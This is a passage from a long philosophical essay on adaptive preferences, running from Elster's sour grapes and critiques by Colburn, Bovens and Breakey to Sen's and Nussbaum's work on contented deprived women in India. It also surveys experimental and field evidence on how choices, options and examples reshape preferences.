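In Elster's main example, a free man would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. All three are open to him. Then he is sent to the camp, where he can only be a prisoner or a guard, and he comes to rank guard first, civilian second and prisoner last.

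| Pair | Preferred while free | Preferred in the camp | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian or prisoner | Civilian | Civilian | No |
| Civilian or guard | Civilian | Guard | Yes |
| Prisoner or guard | Prisoner | Guard | Yes |

In both situations the man most prefers something he can have, but Elster doesn't treat that alone as proof of adaptation. The two reversals violate the condition. If the camp had only made the man indifferent between being a civilian and being a prisoner, while he still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have credited him with a truly Stoic mastery of himself.

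The condition is so strict that the former traveller who lost her income and came to prefer her garden to Rome also violates it. She could become indifferent between the two, but if she prefers the garden, she has adapted further than her circumstances required. Yet she may simply have discovered that she likes gardening, and we can't use the condition to distinguish this from adaptation, because learning can also reverse people's rankings. Nor can we use it to detect adaptation in people whose options have never changed. We can compare the prisoner's preferences with those he had when he was free. If he had been born in the camp, he would have only one set of preferences, and we could not observe a reversal.

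Elster's other test is whether the person is also free to do otherwise. He proposes it in reply to an objection from Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas. If being free meant being able to do whatever one wants, Berlin argued, people could become freer by wanting less, and a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them out of their desires. Elster replies that if a person wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows that she is free not to do it, then lack of alternatives can't be what made her want it. For Elster, her freedom depends on how many such things there are and how important they are.

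The young monk who knows only the monastery passes this test because he is free to leave. The test can therefore rule out adaptation, but not ignorance or manipulation.

Unsatisfied wants can also be evidence that a person has not adapted. If a prisoner longs for the sea and the opera, he probably doesn't enjoy his books merely because they are all he has. Elster thinks this test carries over from freedom to welfare better than the test of whether a person is free to do otherwise. A consumer can always decline a good, so her freedom to decline it is little evidence of why she wants it. For welfare, he therefore claims only that the more options people have, and the more they want things beyond those options, the less likely the options are to have shaped their wants.

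### Were people better off before the factories?

Elster then takes up an old question among historians, whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was good for the people who lived through it. He compares pre-industrial life, industrial life as people experienced it, and an industrial society that gives more people its benefits or gives everyone more of them. He supposes that before industrialisation people liked their own way of life best. Afterwards they rank the more generous industrial society first, their present life second and the old life last. But industrial life has raised their hopes so much that they are less satisfied than their grandparents were. The following invented numbers for total satisfaction fit these assumptions.

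| Whose wants? | Pre-industrial life | Industrial life | More generous industrial life |
|---|---|---|---|
| People before industrialisation | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| People after industrialisation | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Some utilitarians use only the order of people's preferences. They can rank the states within each row, but whether industrial life ranks above what came before depends on the row, and they have no way to choose between rows. Others think we can measure satisfaction and add it up. They compare the 10 that people had before industrialisation with the 7 they have after it, and must conclude that industrialisation made things worse.

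Elster finds that conclusion unacceptable. People who now want a society they don't yet have are no longer just wanting what is available, and he counts this as a gain in autonomy. He denies that the smallest loss of welfare must always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy, and he compares contentment through adaptation to contentment through tranquillisers. But he acknowledges that people may have been frustrated either because they wanted more or because they wrongly expected to get it. A wartime study found that American soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the branches where promotion was more common, which the sociologist Robert Merton blamed on excessive hopes. A utilitarian could dismiss frustration caused by false expectations, and Elster concedes that he can't cleanly separate it from frustration caused by higher aims.

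His argument assumes that the pre-industrial population was more satisfied and asks whether satisfaction is all that matters. It does not show that contented people are badly off. A reader who cares only about well-being, and equates it with satisfaction, could accept every step and still prefer the village to the factory. Holton goes further in his preface, saying the fox would have done better if someone had given him the grapes. That is a claim about the fox's own good, and it needs some reason beyond the fact that the fox adapted.

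### What went wrong with the fox

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, but finds his explanation circular. Elster had no definition of autonomy that satisfied him, and in the book he treated it as whatever is left once we remove the preferences that faulty processes have produced. So he can't explain why adaptation is a faulty process by saying that it undermines autonomy. The fact that adaptation happens unconsciously isn't enough to explain it either, since people don't consciously cultivate their desire for sleep.

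Colburn proposes instead that adaptation involves covert influence. An influence is covert if the person doesn't know about it and it would stop explaining her preference if she did. In an example he borrows, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. Someone in the audience wants ice cream in the interval and supposes she just fancies some. If she learns about the frames, she may find another reason to want it or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain a preference she sincerely regards as her own.

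The fox is in a similar position. He thinks he rejected the grapes because they are sour, and he could not keep thinking so if he knew he believed they were sour only because they hung too high. Colburn would conclude that the fox hasn't decided for himself what is worth wanting. The former traveller may be different. If she can say openly that she took up gardening because she couldn't afford Rome, and still prefers the garden, then no covert influence is sustaining her preference.

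Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown anything to be wrong with preferences that arise covertly. There is some reason for this doubt. A man may have warmed to his future wife because she reminded him of his sister, which would have put him off had he noticed, and they may still have a happy marriage. A covert cause does make a preference weaker evidence of what is good, but other evidence, such as years of happy marriage, can make up for that.

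In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Luc Bovens (1992) argues that sour grapes, unlike character planning, leave a person with incoherent preferences. As Colburn describes this, someone with sour grapes changes her ranking of particular things without reconsidering what makes things of that kind desirable. The fox turns against this bunch while still believing that ripe, juicy grapes are worth eating, so his reasons no longer support his preference. A fox who planned his character would change his reasons too, perhaps by coming to care more about food he could get without jumping.

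Colburn agrees with the philosopher David Zimmerman that this focus on content overlooks some kinds of adaptation. A fox who turned against all grapes, and then against sweetness in general, might end up with perfectly coherent preferences, even though he formed them because one bunch was out of reach. Checking for coherence may catch people who have adapted hastily, but it is less likely to catch those who have had years to bring their other attitudes into line.

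Bruckner thinks that many adaptive preferences are rational. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, quotes his test, on which an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. How she acquired the preference matters less. Breakey's example is Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and it would be a real loss to her if someone stopped her playing.

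On Bruckner's test, the fox who wrongly believes that the grapes are sour would presumably drop his preference once he saw how he had formed it. The fox who merely stopped caring about grapes might well endorse the change, since he has nothing to gain from jumping. But a person's endorsement can be adaptive too. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's case of a wife whose upbringing has taught her to want to be obedient. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she disapproves of herself for that. If she suppressed her reluctance, she would endorse the result, yet her reluctance seems to be the healthier part of her.

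Breakey defends adaptation more warmly. He calls the useful kind Hellenistic, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought it unwise to want what one is unlikely to get. Someone who keeps such a desire suffers disappointment when she fails, anxiety while the outcome is in doubt, and the discomfort of wanting itself. The desire also takes time and effort away from her other aims and gives power over her to anyone who can grant or refuse what she wants. Someone who gets over a former lover after burning the photographs has adapted in the Hellenistic way. Breakey counts such a change as Hellenistic even when it is largely unconscious, so he can accept much of what Elster condemned.

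Breakey thinks the fox goes wrong when he moves from "I had better not want those grapes" to "those grapes are not worth wanting", because his failure to reach them supports only the first thought. Breakey's political conclusion is that a person's adapted preferences deserve respect when she decides what may happen to her, but are a bad basis for allocating opportunities to others. The fox may sensibly give up on the grapes, but his failure does not justify denying them to a fox who could reach them.

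Nautilus' *The Surprising Benefits of Giving Up* reports a review of 235 studies which found that adjusting a goal in the face of obstacles is often more beneficial than persisting. This is some evidence for Breakey's advice to people who face an obstacle they can't remove. Somebody else may still have a duty to remove the obstacle, and that duty may seem less urgent than it is if the person feels better after giving up.

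Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that adaptation can't be what makes such preferences bad, and this objection applies to the fox too. If two foxes are equally indifferent to grapes, one from birth and the other after failing to reach them, their indifference would seem to be bad for both or for neither. On this view, we can criticise the original fox for his false belief about the grapes, or for missing a good meal, but not for having adapted.

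*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* answers that some adaptive preferences do involve a distinctive mistake in reasoning, because people change the content of the reasons behind the new preference. The fox might start out wanting grapes that taste good and end up counting grapes as good only if he can reach them, without noticing that he has changed his standard. This would explain why some adaptive preferences are irrational and others are not.

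Dorsey may well be right about what makes a preference bad while Elster is right that its history matters. If the fox would have rejected the grapes once they were out of reach, whether they were sweet or sour, we can't learn anything from his rejection about how they taste, even if they really are sour.

### Sour grapes in the laboratory

Elster had little experimental evidence about how people devalue what they can't have. The closest research began in 1956, when Jack Brehm asked people to rate several products, let them choose between two, and then asked them to rate the products again. They tended to rate the one they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. Psychologists called this the spreading of alternatives and took it as evidence that choosing changes what people like. Their usual explanation was that people were reducing the dissonance of having given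 up something good.

In 2010, however, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the design could produce the effect even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman likes a toaster at 7 out of 10 and a kettle at 5, but her first ratings are a little careless and she gives both a 6. She then chooses the toaster because she likes it better, which reveals a preference that her first ratings missed. If she rates more carefully the second time, the toaster rises to 7 and the kettle falls to 5. The gap between her ratings has grown by two points, but she likes each item as much as she did before.

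Researchers can remove this effect by adding a group who rate the items twice before choosing. Their choices reveal just as much about what they liked all along, but can't have influenced the second ratings. If the ratings spread further apart among people who chose before rating the items a second time, choosing probably caused the difference. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that psychologists were still publishing studies with the old design and ignoring the criticism.

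Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found an error in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof but recovered a more limited version of the result. They also pointed out that ratings spread in experiments on blind choice, where people don't know which item they are picking, so their choices can't reveal what they already liked. In 2021 Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined the results of experiments designed to avoid the artefact and concluded that choosing does change preferences. So the effect seems to be real, although Brehm's experiment could not establish it.

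It can also last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people rated holiday destinations, chose between similar ones, and rated them again immediately and three years later. After three years, they still gave higher ratings to the destinations they had chosen themselves, but not to those a computer had told them to pick.

That detail makes the research less relevant to the fox. He tried to get the grapes and failed, rather than choosing something else over them. Having an option closed off is more like being instructed by the computer than choosing freely. *Sour grapes and sweet victories* notes that earlier experiments had not tried to separate the effects of choosing, making an effort, and succeeding or failing. Experiments on choice therefore support the general idea that people's wants adjust to their circumstances, but they don't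 show that people come to despise what they were never able to choose.

Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent's *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (2020) came closer to the fable. Its six experiments, with 1,304 participants, tested whether people devalue a goal after falling short of it. The researchers randomly gave people good or poor feedback, on a practice round of a cognitive test in five experiments and on academic performance in the other. People who received poor feedback attached less value to doing well in future. Since the feedback was random, it contained no information about what success would be worth, so these people lowered their estimate of its value for an unrelated reason.

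This is good evidence that people make the fox's mistake. Participants predicted how they would feel about succeeding, so the experiments may have measured a change in what they believed about success more than in how much they wanted it, much as the fox changed his belief about the grapes. However, *The impact of current failures on predicted well-being for future success* describes earlier findings as divergent, with some experiments suggesting that reflecting on failure makes people more motivated.

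None of these participants had had to live without the thing they were judging. Some had failed a practice round but still had the real test ahead of them, and others had given up one holiday destination for another they liked about as much. Such experiments can reveal a tendency, but they can't show how it affects a person over forty years as her neighbours, her parents and her own habits all adapt to the same restriction. She might devalue the unavailable option much more than people do in a laboratory, or she might go on wanting it and learn not to say so.

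Researchers also can't get a rating from before a person's options closed if that happened before she was born. The best substitute is to watch what happens when the options open. If people who gain a choice of work or schooling come to want it and still want it after losing it, they have probably learned something about it, but if they want it only while they have it, they may simply have adapted again.

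## Women who report contentment in deprivation

The participants in those experiments had lost very little, whereas Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher, was thinking of people who have been poor, overworked and ill for most of their lives. *The Standard of Living* (Sen 1985) describes such a person, whom religion, propaganda or social pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen asks whether we can believe this person is doing well just because he is satisfied. He thinks desire is no better as a measure, because people whom society has treated badly often lack the courage to want what luckier people want as a matter of course, and someone who doesn't want a thing she can't afford may have no hope of getting it. Such people may get most of what they want because they want so little. Sen's examples were "the battered slave, the broken unemployed, the hopeless destitute, the tamed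 housewife".

Sen (1987) says in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* that taking pleasure in small mercies makes good sense for someone who sees no prospect of change, since it saves her from constant frustration. But anyone who measures how well she lives by her pleasure or desires will underestimate what she lacks.

Elster looked for adaptation in reversed rankings, such as the prisoner's new preference for being a guard. Sen's argument doesn't need a reversal, since he points out that a person can learn to be happy without something she still values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman who expects little gets 5 units of satisfaction from a thin meal and would get 8 from a full one. Years later she eats full meals but has come to expect more, so a full meal gives her 4 units and a thin one would give her only 2. She has preferred full meals all along, so by her own ranking she is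 better off. Her satisfaction has still fallen from 5 to 4, because the same meal now satisfies her less.

Contentment can also make deprivation worse. Sen treats a household as a bargain between people who gain by cooperating but disagree about how to share the gains. Economists usually assume that each person's share depends on how well she would manage if cooperation broke down, so a wife with no income and nowhere to go gets less. Sen adds that she also gets less if she places little value on her own well-being, or if her family thinks she contributes little. He argues that inequalities often survive because the deprived come to support them.

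Some anthropologists objected that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such families. They said that a typical Indian village woman, if asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer about her family's welfare instead. Sen replied that undernourishment and illness are bad for her whether or not she has formed a view of them. He also used population figures, which don't depend on anyone's answers. In the 1980s India had about 93 women for every 100 men, while Africa had 102. With Africa's ratio and the same number of men, India would have had about 30 million more women.

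### Widows and widowers near Calcutta

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, a rural area near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen used the survey as evidence about self-reports, singling out the answers of widows and widowers.

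| Reported health | Widowers | Widows |
|---|---|---|
| Ill or in "indifferent" health | 48.5% | 2.5% |
| In "indifferent" health | 45.6% | 0% |
| Ill (the difference between the rows above) | 2.9% | 2.5% |

Widows were among the most deprived people in rural India, so it would be surprising if they were much healthier than widowers. Sen concluded that the widows had come to accept poor health as normal. The last row fits his interpretation fairly well, since the two groups reported outright illness about equally often. Nearly all the difference was in the "indifferent" category, where people had to compare their health with some standard of their own.

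Still, a figure of exactly zero is odd. Some widows must have felt better than others, and adaptation would normally reduce complaints without eliminating them. Part of the result may be due to how interviewers asked the question or recorded the answers, or to who answered. In modern Indian surveys the head of the household usually answers for everyone, and *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) found that the odds of a reported ailment were about 1.7 times as high when people answered for themselves. If male relatives answered for the Singur widows, the survey recorded the men's impressions of the women's health.

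The two groups may also have differed in real health. Jensen reports in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* that about 55% of Indian women over sixty were widows, while about 15% of men that age were widowers, partly because husbands were on average six years older than their wives. Widowers could also remarry more easily. Men who were still widowers in 1944 may have been unusually old or sick, because the healthier ones had remarried. This could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

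*Widowhood status, morbidity and mortality in India*, a much later study, followed 82,607 adults from 2004–2005 to 2011–2012 and found that among people who had reported an illness, a larger share of the widowed than of the married died. We would expect this if widowed people mention an illness only when it is serious. But the widowed might also have been older or had worse care, and the study covered widowers as well as widows.

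### Sick in Kerala, well in Bihar

Sen (2002) returned to the problem in *Health*, warning doctors that self-reported illness can be extremely misleading and comparing Indian states to show why. Kerala had the highest literacy in India and a life expectancy of about 74 years, yet its people reported more illness than those of any other state. Bihar had poor schools, few medical facilities and shorter lives, and its people reported very little illness. The United States had even higher reported rates than Kerala for the same diseases.

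Srinivasan and colleagues found the same pattern in the national surveys of 1973–1974 and 2014, with Kerala at the top and Bihar among the states well below the average. *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* gives Kerala's morbidity rate as 112 people per 1,000 in 1995 and 370 in 2014, when the national rates were 56 and 106. It is implausible that Kerala became three times as unhealthy in nineteen years.

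Sen's explanation was that people with schooling and doctors are better able to recognise an illness, while people without them take a treatable condition for a natural state. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports with their diagnostic tests and found that the reports substantially understated both high blood pressure and lung disease. But high blood pressure usually has no symptoms. A man who doesn't know he has it hasn't adjusted his desires to it, and he would presumably answer differently after one visit to a clinic. He isn't resigned to his condition but ignorant of it, and Hausman's conditions exclude that kind of ignorance.

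Kerala may also have more illness to report, because its people live longer and older people are ill more often. Treatment can also raise the number of sick people, because diabetics who would soon die without insulin live for decades with it. Srinivasan and colleagues found that reported illnesses lasted longest in Bihar and similar states. This could be because people there mention only long illnesses, or because untreated illnesses last longer.

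Comparisons between individuals are harder for Sen to explain. If a lack of schooling leads people to underreport illness, the least educated should report the least of it. Srinivasan and colleagues found the opposite in the 2014 survey of 333,104 people. The odds of reporting a recent ailment were about 40% lower among people with more than twelve years of education than among the illiterate. They cite a 2009 study by S. V. Subramanian and colleagues that found a similar result in earlier surveys. But *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although poorer people die younger.

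These findings can all be true. Uneducated people may be so much sicker that they report more illness even though they overlook much of it. Their surroundings may also matter more than their own schooling, since an illiterate woman in Kerala has literate neighbours and a clinic nearby. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, tested this more carefully than a comparison of two states can, using objective indicators of disability and ill health alongside elderly people's ratings of their own health. They found that the region women lived in generally had a significant effect on how they perceived their health.

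So the surveys are a good reason not to compare health across Indian states by asking people how they feel, but they are much weaker evidence that the people of Bihar, or the widows of Singur, had become content with being ill.

### Capabilities instead of satisfaction

Sen thought that measuring what people own came closer to the truth than measuring satisfaction or desire, but was still wrong, because people differ in what they can do with the same goods. He imagines two poor people, one of whom earns and eats more than the other but is more undernourished, because he has a parasitic disease and a high metabolic rate. Nobody would say he has the higher standard of living.

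Sen proposed looking directly at how people live. He called the things a person manages to do or be her functionings. Examples include being well nourished, reading, and taking part in the life of the community. Her capabilities are her real opportunities to achieve these functionings. One functioning he took from Adam Smith is appearing in public without shame, which may require leather shoes in one society but not in another. Happiness also counts, but only as one functioning among several.

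The approach doesn't specify which capabilities matter most or who decides. Sen preferred to leave this to public discussion, but Martha Nussbaum, the American philosopher who developed the approach with him, thought a government needed a list of the most important capabilities.

### Vasanti, Jayamma and the list

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum argues for her list of central capabilities through the lives of women she met in India. Vasanti, from Ahmedabad, had a husband who gambled, drank and beat her. Her hope of having children ended when he had a vasectomy to collect a government cash payment. She stayed with him for years. According to Nussbaum, she seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of what women must put up with after leaving their own family for their husband's. She didn't think of it as a violation of her rights. She eventually went back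 to her brothers, and later repaid what she owed them with a loan from the Self-Employed Women's Association, a union of poor working women. When Nussbaum met her, she was spending much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln, where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while hers supported the children. She didn't protest, because she saw no prospect of change. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they had not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government.

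Nussbaum uses these cases to argue against two ways of choosing political principles. The first, which she calls subjective welfarism, treats all existing preferences as equally good grounds for policy. On this view, if the Andhra women don't ask for clean water, they don't need it. She calls the second platonism, though she doubts that Plato held it. Platonists ignore what people want once they have an independent argument about what is good, so they would have no reason to care that the Andhra women are pleased with the changes and wouldn't go back.

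Her own method begins with an independent argument about what a life worthy of human dignity requires. From this she draws ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason; affiliation with others; a relationship with other species and nature; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings. She then compares the list with what people want when they are informed and unafraid. Broad agreement gives the list some additional support, but she never treats desire as decisive.

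Nussbaum admits that this overrides some preferences women have about their own lives. Her main protection against paternalism is that governments should guarantee capabilities and leave it to people whether to use them. Guaranteeing food, for example, gives a starving person the choice to eat and leaves everyone free to fast. This offers some protection, but a woman who thinks her husband should decide where she goes may not want the law to give her the choice at all, and her community may change once other women start deciding for themselves.

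Nussbaum's argument also makes the three cases look more alike than they are. The Andhra women lacked information about water and nutrition. Jayamma knew that men earned more, and kept quiet because protest was useless. Vasanti knew that being beaten was bad for her and had not come to want it, so it is hard to say which of her preferences Nussbaum needs a list to correct.

### Making the best of bad options

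In *Adaptive Preference* (2007), the American philosopher Harriet Baber objects that Nussbaum's women don't have the preferences Nussbaum attributes to them. For Baber, preferring one thing to another means being disposed to choose it when both are available. Vasanti stayed with her abusive husband when the alternative was destitution, which shows that she preferred the marriage to destitution, but not that she preferred it to a peaceful marriage. She never had that choice, and would surely have taken the peaceful marriage if she had.

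Jayamma fits the argument even better. If the kiln owner had offered her a man's wage, she would not have turned it down on principle. Her silence showed only that she didn't expect an offer. Baber concludes that a desire theorist can explain what is wrong in both lives without a list of objective goods, because the women want something better and aren't getting it. If a woman would refuse the alternative even after seeing it clearly, Baber sees no reason to call her badly off for lacking it.

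Baber seems right that contentment often reflects what a woman expects, and that her preferences may be much the same as everyone else's, as with Sen's woman with the thin meal. But Baber relies heavily on what people would choose, and that can depend on when they are offered the choice. The Andhra women might have refused to walk further for clean water before they learnt that the nearer water made their children ill. A wife raised to believe that women need less food may give an extra portion to her son, however often she is offered one. Baber can reply that these women would choose differently if they knew more, but she then has to say which additional knowledge counts. A believer in objective goods will suspect her of selecting whatever knowledge makes the women choose well.

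In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan criticises two stereotypes in Western feminists' descriptions of such choices: the "prisoner of patriarchy", who complies only because others force her, and the "dupe of patriarchy", who complies because she has absorbed the values that harm her. Narayan contrasts these stereotypes with the secluded women of the Pirzada community in Delhi, Sufi families who look after a shrine. These women told interviewers that the veil was hot and awkward and that seclusion limited their education and movement, but they also valued their reputation for propriety and the standing it gave their families.

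Narayan, following the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti, describes this as bargaining with patriarchy. The women would happily drop some parts of the bundle they face and keep others, but they can't separate the parts, and they would lose a great deal by refusing the whole. A woman who accepts the bundle knows what she is giving up, so she isn't a dupe. Narayan therefore thinks the state should respect the choices of adults who are not under outright coercion, even when they choose within tight limits. A law banning the veil removes one part of the bundle without giving the women anything in return, and a family might respond by keeping them indoors altogether.

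A bargain can be unfair even when a woman knows its terms, and Narayan doesn't claim otherwise. Sen's account of the household helps to explain the unfairness, because the terms a woman can get depend on what would happen to her if she refused. If she could still earn a living and keep her children, she would get better terms, whatever she thinks about women's proper place. This is an argument for governments to improve women's fallback position before trying to change their attitudes.

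### Testing the diagnosis with the women concerned

Serene Khader, another American philosopher, agrees that outsiders misdiagnose women's preferences, but thinks that development workers still need the concept of adaptive preferences. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she defines an "inappropriately adaptive preference" as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing and that the person formed in conditions that were bad for her flourishing. There must also be reason to believe that the person might change the preference if she examined it and lived in better conditions.

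A woman can meet this definition without lacking autonomy. Khader thinks the usual mistake is to assume that she lacks it, since a woman can reason well, hold firm values and still prefer something that harms her. Under the definition, adaptation also isn't bad in itself. A woman who gives up an impossible ambition for a good life she can have does not meet the first condition.

Khader also expects these preferences to affect only part of a woman's life. A woman may think that women should eat last and still insist that her daughters go to school, or she may defer to her husband about money but run a credit group skilfully. So a development worker who finds one harmful preference is not justified in discounting everything else the woman says. Her other values are the best place to start a conversation about the harmful preference.

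The worker treats her diagnosis as a suspicion and tests it by talking with the woman. She begins with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing that people from different cultures could accept. She finds out what the woman thinks she gains from the practice, and they work out together what, if anything, should change. For example, a woman may eat less than her husband and sons because the family has too little food and the men need their strength to earn. She may instead be afraid of a beating, or believe that women's bodies need less food. In the first case the family needs more food, and in the second the woman needs protection. Only the belief about women's bodies is a good candidate for an inappropriately adaptive preference.

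Khader's *Identifying Adaptive Preferences in Practice* (2013) lists common misdiagnoses. Development workers may look for a psychological fault when the obstacle is a law, low wages or a violent relative. They may overlook a trade-off and conclude that a woman who sacrifices some of her health for social standing does not care about her health. They may also mistake a different way of living well for deprivation, and Elizabeth Barnes argues that people make this mistake about disability.

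One weakness of the method is that an aid agency that controls a loan or a food ration is not an equal partner in discussion, and a woman can easily discover which answer it wants. "Might change" is also a low standard, for the same reason that "might prefer" was in the general argument about the contented being. But a diagnosis based on Khader's definition can at least be tested. If a woman has safety, food and good information, has discussed the question at length, and still prefers her old way of life, the worker should conclude that the diagnosis was probably wrong.

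### When options and examples changed

Field studies can show what women say after something in their lives has changed. In *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster studied the spread of cable television in rural India. Many of the programmes showed city women who worked, handled money and argued with their husbands. Jensen and Oster interviewed women in 180 villages every year from 2001 to 2003, and cable reached 21 of the villages for the first time in that period. They compared changes in those 21 villages with changes in the rest.

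Women were asked in which of six situations a husband would be justified in beating his wife, such as when she neglected the house or went out without telling him. The average number they accepted fell by about 0.16 within about a year of cable arriving, a modest but quick change. Women also became less likely to want a son rather than a daughter, and fewer became pregnant. Companies rather than researchers decided which villages got cable, so something else changing in those villages might explain these results. Jensen and Oster found no sign that attitudes there had already been shifting before cable arrived, which makes this less likely.

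*Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (2012), by Lori Beaman and colleagues, is closer to a true experiment. India reserves a third of village council leaderships for women, and in West Bengal the authorities choose the villages at random. The researchers surveyed 8,453 adolescents and their parents in 495 villages. Parents were generally less ambitious for girls than for boys. In villages that had had a woman leader for two terms, the gap in ambitions was 20% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among the adolescents themselves than in villages that had never had a reserved post. The gap in schooling had disappeared, and girls spent less time on housework.

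The researchers found no evidence that young women's job opportunities had improved, so they attributed the change mainly to the example of the leaders. This supports Sen's claim that people want less when they see no prospect of more. But the seats changed families' hopes for girls who still had most of their lives ahead of them, and the study contains less evidence about women like Jayamma, for whom school was no longer possible.

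*On Her Own Account* (2021) reports a more recent experiment, which gave women more control over their pay rather than new examples to follow. Erica Field and colleagues gave rural Indian women bank accounts. For some women, chosen at random, the government paid their public works wages into the new account instead of to the male head of the household, and some also learnt how to use the account. Women who got both the direct payment and the training worked more than women who got only an account, and later they had also become more accepting of women working. Baber would expect the increase in work, since the women took a better option once they had it. The change in attitudes suggests that even a sincere belief about a woman's place may depend partly on her options, including who receives her pay.

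### Does satisfaction adapt?

These studies measured attitudes and ambitions. Sen's claim was also about satisfaction, and here the evidence is more divided.

In *The Half-Life of Happiness*, Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Raimundo Undurraga (2018) studied a charity that gave small prefabricated houses to very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. The charity could not serve everyone, so it chose recipients by lottery. Families who got a house became much more satisfied with their lives than those who didn't. After an average of about eight months, 60% of that gain had disappeared.

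Satisfaction fell while the new houses stayed the same. The roofs presumably still kept out the rain, and families still slept on a proper floor. This is good evidence for Sen's view that satisfaction is a poor measure of what someone has. However, it concerns adaptation to an improvement and doesn't show that the families had been content in their shacks. Their satisfaction rose when they moved, which suggests that they hadn't been.

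In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi tested whether people adapt to being poor. They followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012, and compared people's life satisfaction before they became poor with their satisfaction in each year of poverty that followed. Satisfaction fell when people became poor, and fell further the poorer they were. If people had adapted, it should have recovered while they remained poor, but the researchers found little evidence that it did.

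The German result is a serious problem for the view that people get used to whatever happens to them, but less of a problem for Sen's argument about village women. Most of the Germans had known a better life, still saw it around them, and could hope to return to it. Sen was writing about people without that comparison or hope. The German result should still make us hesitate to assume that a poor person's complaints will fade, or that her silence means she has stopped minding.

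### What a changed answer shows

Suppose a woman tells an interviewer in 2001 that a husband may beat a wife who burns the dinner, and in 2003 that he may not. She may have learnt something, for example that the law forbids such beatings or that many wives are not beaten. If so, her later answer is the better evidence, for the same reason that the hens' second choice was better evidence than their first.

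Or the norm around her may have changed. If most people approve of what their neighbours approve of, a woman who hears new opinions on television will adopt them, but she would also have come to approve of obedience if the programmes had praised it. Her new answer would then reflect her surroundings just as her old one did. We might still think the new answer correct, but for a reason other than her change of mind, such as the injuries.

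A woman who stops saying that beatings are justified may never have believed it. A wife whose mother-in-law is listening has good reason to say they are, and a new income or a sympathetic neighbour may make it safe to say otherwise. Claire Cullen's *Method Matters* (2023) compared direct questions about domestic violence with a list method in Rwanda and Nigeria. In the list method, a woman says only how many statements on a list are true of her, not which ones, so the interviewer can't tell whether she has reported a beating. Cullen found more violence with the list than with direct questions, which suggests that women hide a good deal when asked directly.

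The opposite problem arises when an interviewer seems to want a progressive answer. When the Andhra women told Nussbaum, almost in chorus, that they were cleaner now, she was a visitor asking about the programme that had taught them to be. Diva Dhar, Tarun Jain and Seema Jayachandran tried to address this problem in *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes* (2022). They randomly chose schools in the Indian state of Haryana to hold regular classroom discussions about gender equality for more than two years. Pupils' stated attitudes became more egalitarian by 0.18 of a standard deviation. The researchers had also measured each pupil's tendency to give answers that make a good impression, and pupils with a strong tendency did not account for the effect. Mere politeness is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the study can't show whether attitudes changed because of new information or a new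 norm, since the discussions supplied both.

Elster's reversibility test could help show whether women changed their view because they learned something or because they adopted a new norm. For example, researchers could ask women again after they move to a village where nobody shares their new view. If a woman had only been afraid to speak, asking her anonymously in 2001 should have revealed her view. Most studies don't follow women for long enough, or ask in enough different ways, to tell these explanations apart.

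Vasanti's history contains something of each. She had lived with the beatings and then without them, so she could compare the two. She had joined women who called such treatment a crime, and she no longer depended on her husband for a place to live. Any of these changes might have affected what she said about violence, but she already knew before them that the beatings hurt.

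## Patients and disabled people who rate their lives higher than outsiders do

Sen and Nussbaum doubted that women who seemed content with too little food or a violent husband were doing well, and many people agree with them. Disabled people also tend to report more satisfaction than outsiders expect, but here many philosophers and researchers conclude that the outsiders are wrong. In both cases, people in a restricted situation say that life is good, and outsiders suspect them of having adapted to something bad. That suspicion alone can't justify rejecting the women's reports while accepting a contented wheelchair user's, so anyone who does both has to point to some other difference between the cases.

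Disability is also a test of Mill's appeal to competent judges, because many disabled people have lived both with and without a disability. A woman who lost her sight at forty can compare being blind with being sighted, whereas most of the people who pity her have only ever been sighted.

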